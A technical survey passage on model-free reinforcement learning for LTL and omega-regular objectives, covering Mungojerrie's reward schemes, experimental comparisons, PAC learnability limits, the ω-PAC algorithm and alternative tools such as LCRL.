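Raising $\zeta$ makes rewards rarer. Dense limit-reachability is meant to solve this problem by giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. In 2023 Hahn and colleagues compared the dense scheme with the original on the task of steering two robots safely across a slippery grid to a goal. They used Q-learning for both schemes, with $\zeta=0.99$ and a discount factor of 0.99999, and kept training short to see which scheme would learn the task sooner.

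A reward scheme can look bad only because the learner's settings don't suit it. Hahn and colleagues therefore varied the learning rate and the exploration rate, which is the probability that the agent tries a random action, and averaged ten runs for each combination. The 32,000 runs took about 79 hours on a single processor core. Each run averaged roughly nine seconds and 1.7 million steps.

Under some combinations, agents with the dense scheme consistently learned strategies with a satisfaction probability of 1. Agents with the original scheme did not manage this under any combination.

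The dense scheme gave worse value estimates than the original scheme. Hahn and colleagues converted each agent's estimate for the initial state into a probability and subtracted the model checker's figure. The dense scheme's estimates were too low everywhere, even for agents with perfect strategies. Under the original scheme, agents that did well had estimates that were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The dense scheme's estimates were likely low because a strategy that always succeeds is worth about 100 under that scheme at this $\zeta$, while the table starts at 0 and rises in small steps. An agent can still have a perfect strategy because it can rank its actions correctly long before its estimates are accurate.

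A larger search by the same team in 2020, also in Mungojerrie, had found that the dense scheme performed worse than the original. It covered 11 models and 207,900 runs and used over 100 days of processor time. On the larger frozen lake, the fastest setting that met the team's criteria took 0.94 seconds with the original scheme and 8.98 seconds with the dense one. Some of the dense scheme's estimates were also about 3.5 times too high. The multi-discounted scheme performed about as well as the original.

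Part of the disagreement comes from how the team picked the winning settings. In 2020 it first discarded every setting whose value estimate was more than 5% below the maximum. It inferred that maximum from the estimates, so a few inflated ones could disqualify many settings that had produced good strategies. The 2023 comparison ranked settings by the model checker's probability. The dense scheme looks better for someone who only needs a good strategy than for someone who also needs to know, without a model checker, how good it is. But the evidence in its favour comes from one task.

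The 2020 search also included reward on accept, an unfaithful scheme that gives a reward for each acceptance. It was usually the slowest scheme, but it produced near-optimal strategies on all 11 models. In the model "riskReward", the agent chooses between accepting at every step with probability 0.9 and accepting at every other step with certainty. The risky option yields more reward under this scheme, but the agents chose the safe one because they had not yet learned the strategy that maximised their reward. Good benchmark results therefore do not prove that a scheme is faithful.

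### Two automata for the same objective

Different automata can express the same objective, and some are easier to learn with. Hahn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the formula (F G x) ∨ (G F y), which requires that x holds forever from some point on or that y keeps recurring. They compared two automata with two states each. In both, the agent starts in a state where it waits for y and can move to the other state if it guesses that x will hold from then on. The strict automaton makes this move permanent, while the forgiving one returns the agent to the waiting state if y occurs.

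They built a model to exploit this difference. The agent randomly enters one of two long chains. In one, it sees x for a long time and then only y, so betting on x early guarantees failure with the strict automaton. In the other, it sees y for a long time and then only x, so it must eventually bet on x to succeed.

The agents used Q-learning and the multi-discounted scheme with default settings. Hahn and colleagues trained them for 20,000 episodes, checked their strategies at intervals, and averaged 1,000 runs for each combination. They also tried optimistic starting values, setting every entry in the agent's Q-table to 0.8 instead of 0. This encourages exploration because an action looks good until the agent has tried it.

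Only the agents that combined the strict automaton with starting values of 0 failed to learn the optimal strategy in 20,000 episodes, although they do learn it with enough training. A user who must use a strict automaton can therefore avoid the problem by changing the learner.

Both automata have two states, so size can't explain the result. A translator that only minimises the number of states could miss an automaton that is easier to learn with. It is unclear how common such cases are, since the experiment used one formula and a model designed to bring out the effect. In the manual's demonstration with the same formula, a handmade automaton needed far fewer episodes than a translated one. That is weaker evidence, because Hahn and colleagues used a single random seed and automata of different sizes.

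### A game too large to check by eye

The last case study from 2023 is a pursuit game on a 6 × 6 grid, where working out the best strategy on paper is impractical, unlike for the gambler with 7 units to win. The pursuer and the evader take turns choosing a direction, and if no wall is in the way, the player moves one or two squares with equal probability. One square is a trap, and the evader wins if the pursuer ever steps on it. Otherwise, to win, the evader must visit the trap only finitely often and be at least five squares from the pursuer infinitely often.

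A deterministic parity automaton with two states captures all of this. As long as the pursuer has avoided the trap, the automaton assigns priority 2 when the evader is on the trap, 1 when the players are far apart and 0 when they are close. To win, the evader needs the highest recurring priority to be odd. If the evader keeps returning to the trap, that priority is 2 and the evader loses, however often it gets far from the pursuer.

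With 36 squares for each player, there are 1,296 pairs of positions, before counting whose turn it is. Hahn and colleagues exported the learned strategy to a file and drew it as a set of coloured grids, in which the evader mostly moves away from the pursuer. The grids make the strategy plausible but could not establish that it was optimal from the initial state, which Hahn and colleagues verified with the model checker.

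### Learning without resets

All the experiments so far restart the agent at regular intervals, but a factory controller may have to learn from a single unbroken run. In 2022, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues compared their average scheme with limit-reachability and the multi-discounted scheme on unbroken runs in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They name Mungojerrie as their implementation, and the tool includes all three schemes. The average scheme used Differential Q-learning, and the two discounted schemes used ordinary Q-learning.

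Reward schemes other than the average scheme are at a disadvantage when training has no episodes. Suppose the objective is (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a), and the automaton makes the agent commit to one of the two halves. An agent that breaks its commitment can't take another accepting transition until the next episode, so without episodes the rest of its training is wasted. The average scheme lets the agent restart the automaton, at a penalty, while the environment carries on.

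Kazemi and colleagues used ten models in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For each scheme and model, they drew 200 random combinations of settings from wide ranges, such as 0.5 to 0.995 for $\zeta$, and trained for 10 million steps on each combination. They chose this over tuning because there might have been no good settings to find. On every model, at least one combination for the average scheme produced a strategy with satisfaction probability 1. On many models, no combination for either discounted scheme did.

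This is good evidence that the average-reward scheme as a whole works without resets, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of average rewards. The scheme also lets the agent restart the automaton, and the implementation forces a restart whenever acceptance has become impossible. Kazemi and colleagues did not test a discounted scheme with the same restarts, so the restarts could account for much of the difference.

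They then let the discounted schemes use episodes, while the average scheme still had to learn from one run. This time they tuned every scheme by hand for speed and confirmed with a model checker that the learned strategies were optimal. The table gives the average training time in seconds over five runs.

| Model | Product states | Average, no resets | Limit-reachability, with resets | Multi-discounted, with resets |
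|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

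Each scheme was fastest on three models, and they tied on the tenth. Kazemi and colleagues call their method competitive, which seems fair given that it had to recover from its own mistakes. But it was slowest on the two largest products, and took more than five times as long as the multi-discounted scheme on "doublegrid". Ten models are too few to tell whether that is a trend. The times also depend on how well the researchers tuned each scheme, and they had designed one of the schemes themselves. The same is true of most comparisons in Mungojerrie, because its developers invented most of its schemes.

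The journal version of March 2026 reprints these times unchanged and adds seven tasks, each with two goals. The agent must maximize the probability of satisfying an omega-regular objective and, among the strategies that do so, collect as much ordinary reward per step as it can. These goals can conflict. In a two-state example, the agent earns 1 per step for staying in one state, but the objective requires it to visit the other infinitely often. If it stays for $k$ steps between visits, it earns an average of $k/(k+2)$ per step. It can get arbitrarily close to 1 by making the visits rarer, but no strategy with finite memory reaches 1.

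Kazemi and colleagues again trained without resets and tuned the settings by hand. The agents satisfied the objective with probability 1 on all seven tasks, in under two seconds each. They earned an average reward of 0.999 on the task where the best possible is 1, and between −0.100 and 0.004 on the other six, where the best possible is 0. Two results are slightly above that maximum, so the reward figures must be estimates with a small error, unlike the exact probabilities a model checker can compute.

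## How other researchers have used and extended the tool

In their 2023 paper, Hahn and colleagues list eleven works with experimental results from Mungojerrie. The tool's six developers wrote six together, and one or more of them co-wrote another three. The other two, a thesis by Šimovec and a study of how much an agent can learn from a limited number of samples, came from outside the team. The study is the most substantial independent use of the tool.

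### Which objectives can an agent learn with a guarantee?

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked whether a learner can guarantee a good strategy after a bounded amount of training. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After $N$ sampled transitions, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a strategy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. $N$ may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Learners that meet these conditions are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and they exist for discounted rewards.

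Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL objective has a PAC learner if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. The formula $a\land\mathsf{X}\,a$ is finitary because two steps are enough. The formula F goal is not finitary, because a run that has not reached the goal may still reach it later. The charging robot's objective and the gambler's are not finitary either.

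The proof for F h, "eventually reach h", uses two MDPs with three states each. The agent starts in g and has two actions. One leads to h with probability $p$ and the other leads to a dead end q with probability $p$; otherwise the agent stays in g. The two MDPs differ only in which action leads to h and which leads to q. In both, the best strategy is to repeat the action that can lead to h until the agent gets there, which succeeds with probability 1.

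Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, its observations are the same in both MDPs. Whatever strategy it picks, the satisfaction probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1, so for $\varepsilon<1/2$ the strategy can be near-optimal in only one of them. In at least one of the MDPs, a learner that has seen no exit therefore fails at least half the time. The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$, so the guarantee requires $\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta$, or

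$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

At $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 15 samples for $p=0.1$, 1,609 for $p=0.001$, and 1.6 million for $p=10^{-6}$, although the MDP has three states and two actions in every case. Someone who does not know $p$ therefore can't choose an $N$ that is sure to be large enough. The bound applies even to a learner that can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

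Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every non-finitary objective by changing the labels and, where necessary, replacing single states with chains or loops. For G F charger, g and h get the label "charger" and q does not. The agent eventually leaves g whatever it does, so it meets the objective exactly when it ends up in h. In general, every non-finitary objective has some run that stays undecided, because at every point some other continuation would reverse the verdict.

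For finitary objectives, the agent can receive a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula within the fixed number of steps, and a known algorithm for fixed-length tasks then gives a polynomial bound. The bound can still be very large because the automaton's size may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved the weaker result that at least one safety objective has no PAC learner.

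The theorem is consistent with the proofs that some reward schemes are faithful because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a good value of $\zeta$ depends on the transition probabilities. They conjecture that a PAC learner exists for each scheme once the scheme's parameters are fixed. But such a learner would guarantee only near-maximal reward, and with those parameters the strategy that earns the most reward may not be the one most likely to meet the objective.

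### Fifteen algorithms on a modified Mungojerrie

Yang and colleagues then tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when $p$ is small. They combined five reward schemes with three learners (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and Sarsa), which gave 15 algorithms. The schemes were reward on accept, multi-discounted, limit-reachability, its dense version, and a variant that discounts by $\zeta$ instead of ending the episode at random. Mungojerrie 1.0 already included all of these.

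One group of researchers changed Mungojerrie so that it could estimate success rates from many runs in parallel. They also let the learning rate shrink over time, as the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires. They set the rate to $k/(k+t)$, where $t$ is the step number and $k$ is 10 or 30 depending on the learner.

The first test used the objective F h and the three-state MDP. Yang and colleagues set $\varepsilon=0.1$ and tried five values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 training lengths from 10 to 100,000 samples. For each of the 105 combinations, they repeated training until they could estimate the probability of learning a near-optimal strategy to within a standard deviation of 0.01.

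For every value of $p$, this probability started at 0 and rose to 1 along an S-shaped curve. It probably started at 0 rather than one half because Mungojerrie picks at random between actions with equal values. An agent that does so in g has a one-half probability of reaching h, and that is not within 0.1 of the optimum. As $p$ fell, the agents needed more samples to have a 90% chance of success. All 15 algorithms showed the same pattern.

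Yang and colleagues describe the growth in samples as exponential, but this need not mean exponential in $1/p$. They lowered $p$ by a factor of about 3.2 each time, so a requirement proportional to $1/p$ would grow by the same factor at each step. Their theoretical lower bound grows at roughly this rate.

They repeated the test on a grid from the 2014 paper by Sadigh and colleagues, with the objective F goal. Some cells trap the agent forever, and in the others it fails to move with probability $p$, which ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Training lasted up to 90,000 steps, or 150,000 for algorithms that needed longer, and the results were similar.

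The tests show that the difficulty in the theorem affects algorithms people use, on a problem where the best strategy is to repeat a single action. They do not compare reward schemes. On the three-state MDP, even reward on accept favours the right action, because only h ever yields a reward.

### A guarantee that needs one more number

Three of Mungojerrie's developers, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, responded to this result in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). They argued that the numbers of states and actions do not fully describe how hard an MDP is to learn. They added a quantity called the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time, $T$, which measures how long an agent has to watch a run before it can tell how the run will continue forever.

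For a fixed strategy, $T$ is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run has entered a set of states it never leaves and has visited every state in that set at least twice. For an MDP, $T$ is the largest such number over all memoryless strategies.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, is model-based: it estimates the transition probabilities and computes a strategy from them. It works as follows.

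1. The algorithm treats each state-action pair as unknown until it has sampled the pair $k$ times. In its model, an unknown pair leads straight to guaranteed success.
2. It computes the best strategy for this optimistic model and follows it for $T$ steps in the real environment. Because unknown pairs look attractive, the strategy seeks them out.
3. It updates the model and repeats. It stops once it knows all the pairs in the states that its strategy can reach within $T$ steps.

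For $N$ states and $K$ actions, Perez and colleagues set

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{N^2T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2NK}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

and proved that the resulting strategy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also proved that the number of steps on which the algorithm's current strategy is more than $9\varepsilon$ from the optimum is polynomial in $N$, $K$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

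This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because $T$ depends on the transition probabilities. In the three-state MDP with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $T$ is about 23 steps at $p=0.1$ and about 2,300 at $p=0.001$, so a bound that may grow with $T$ can grow as $p$ shrinks. Yang and colleagues ruled out only bounds that do not depend on the transition probabilities, and they suggested knowing more about the environment as a way forward.

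The user, however, has to supply $T$ or an upper bound on it. Perez and colleagues show how to calculate an upper bound from the smallest nonzero transition probability, but this bound can grow exponentially with the number of states. Overestimating $T$ makes $k$ larger, since $k$ grows with the square of $T$, and the proof does not apply if $T$ is underestimated.

Perez and colleagues built ω-PAC inside Mungojerrie, which could already compute optimal strategies for a known model. They tested it on a small grid where the agent must keep visiting two cells forever and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, training took about 40 minutes. The formula sets $k$ at about 71 million samples for each of the 48 state-action pairs. Even then, ω-PAC guarantees only that the strategy is within 0.3 of the optimum with probability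 0.9.

The strategies were much better than that. Perez and colleagues never saw a run produce a suboptimal one, and they suggest that $k$ may be larger than necessary. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, a far smaller $k$ was usually enough, but lowering $k$ means losing the guarantee.

### Extensions to other models and objectives

Šimovec's 2021 thesis is about turning nondeterministic Büchi automata into slim ones, the kind that the developers designed for learning.

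Most extensions of the tool come from its developers and their collaborators. Dole, Gupta, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) added support for continuous-time MDPs, in which the time between transitions also matters. Lavaei, Somenzi, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) used Mungojerrie in work on MDPs with continuous state spaces. They considered objectives that a run can permanently satisfy after finitely many steps, such as reaching a goal.

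All six developers wrote the 2021 paper on branching processes, where the task is to minimise the expected total cost until all the entities have died out. The manual by Hahn and colleagues includes an example with entities of types A and B. For an A, one action costs 2 and produces two new As with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. If the agent always takes it, the expected cost $v$ satisfies $v=2+0.1\cdot 2v$, so $v=2.5$. The other action costs only 1 but turns the A into a B, which adds a further cost to remove. Even with the best choice for B, always taking this action costs about 3.33 in total. Q-learning has to learn which action is better without being given the probabilities.

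The six also combined temporal logic with ordinary rewards in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023). The paper describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. A dangling wire blocks the shortest route, so the robot can either take a longer route or try to fix the wire, with a 1/5 chance of being disabled. If each completed round earns a reward, the robot does best to take the risk, because the shorter route brings later rewards sooner. LTL alone can require the robot to patrol forever, but it can't express a mild preference, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

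An omega-regular reward machine is a Büchi automaton whose transitions also carry rewards. The agent should first maximise the probability of acceptance and then, among the strategies that do so, maximise discounted reward. To learn this with Q-learning, Hahn and colleagues split each run into two phases. The agent first collects ordinary rewards, with a 1% chance at each step of moving to the second phase. That phase uses limit-reachability, but with a large reward $f$ for reaching the sink. If $f$ is large enough, no gain in ordinary reward can outweigh a lower probability of acceptance.

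Hahn and colleagues tested the method in Mungojerrie on nine tasks, with products of 6 to 1,254 states. Training took between 0.3 and 165 seconds. The learned strategies' values matched the ones the researchers computed from the full models, and on the patrol task the robot avoided the wire. They chose the settings separately for each task, so the times don't show how well the method would work without tuning.

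### Adoption and alternatives

The 2023 paper by Hahn and colleagues had five Scopus citations and 172 downloads, according to a March 2026 copy of its University of Twente page, which does not date the citation count. The citation count understates the tool's use because it covers only that paper. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite the 2021 description of version 1.0 by Hahn and colleagues. Papers that use the reward schemes may also cite the works that introduced those schemes instead of the tool.

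Some recent work on the same problem builds on these ideas without running the tool. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (October 2026), Chang and Bansal cite three of the Mungojerrie team's papers on reward schemes and automata but use their own learner, written in Python. They object that nobody can certify a fixed choice of the schemes' parameters in advance.

Their algorithm, Quasar, needs no such parameter. It is Q-learning without a discount factor, for reaching a target state. Chang and Bansal proved that it converges if the agent can't avoid the final states forever. This condition rules out the problem that Hahn and colleagues described for undiscounted Q-learning, where an action that returns to the same state keeps an inflated value. Other MDPs need preprocessing that merges each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state. Chang and Bansal did this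 for three of their nine benchmarks before training.

The version of Quasar that updates its table backwards after each episode converged on all nine benchmarks. Chang and Bansal compared it only with Staged-PAC, a model-based algorithm, because they saw little point in comparing it with methods that lack the same guarantee of convergence. How Mungojerrie's schemes would perform on these benchmarks is therefore unknown.

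Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues present Staged-PAC in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026). They also cite the Mungojerrie team's papers on reward schemes and have released their own implementation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits Hahn and colleagues with refuting the 2014 scheme and presents a different product construction and learning algorithm for LTL.

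Mungojerrie's average scheme is guaranteed to work only for certain objectives and MDPs. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), Le, Wagner and colleagues proved that every omega-regular objective can be translated into average rewards that preserve optimal strategies if the rewards can depend on a finite memory of the run. Without that memory, such a translation does not always exist. They also proved that an agent can learn any omega-regular objective in the limit. This does not conflict with the result of Yang and colleagues, because convergence in the limit need not happen by any set time.

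Kazemi and colleagues first posted their later work on average rewards in May 2025. Its implementation is on the Mungojerrie site, but three of the authors are also developers of the tool.

LCRL (*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*), by Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, is an alternative tool. It also turns LTL objectives into rewards and tracks the environment and the automaton side by side, but it is a Python package for unknown environments, including ones with continuous states and actions. The environment only has to reset, carry out an action and output the labels of the current state. The user also has to supply a limit-deterministic automaton, for example from the translator Owl.

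LCRL is the more natural choice for someone with a simulator but no explicit model. Mungojerrie suits a researcher who wants to know exactly how good a learned strategy is, which its model checker can compute if given the full model. LCRL's documentation describes its strategies as "certified" to satisfy the formula with maximum probability. The theorem of Yang and colleagues means that, for objectives that are not finitary, no fixed amount of training in an unknown environment can justify that description. Yang and colleagues say that an earlier method by Hasanbeig and others, like the Mungojerrie team's own schemes, matches the LTL objective only in the limit.
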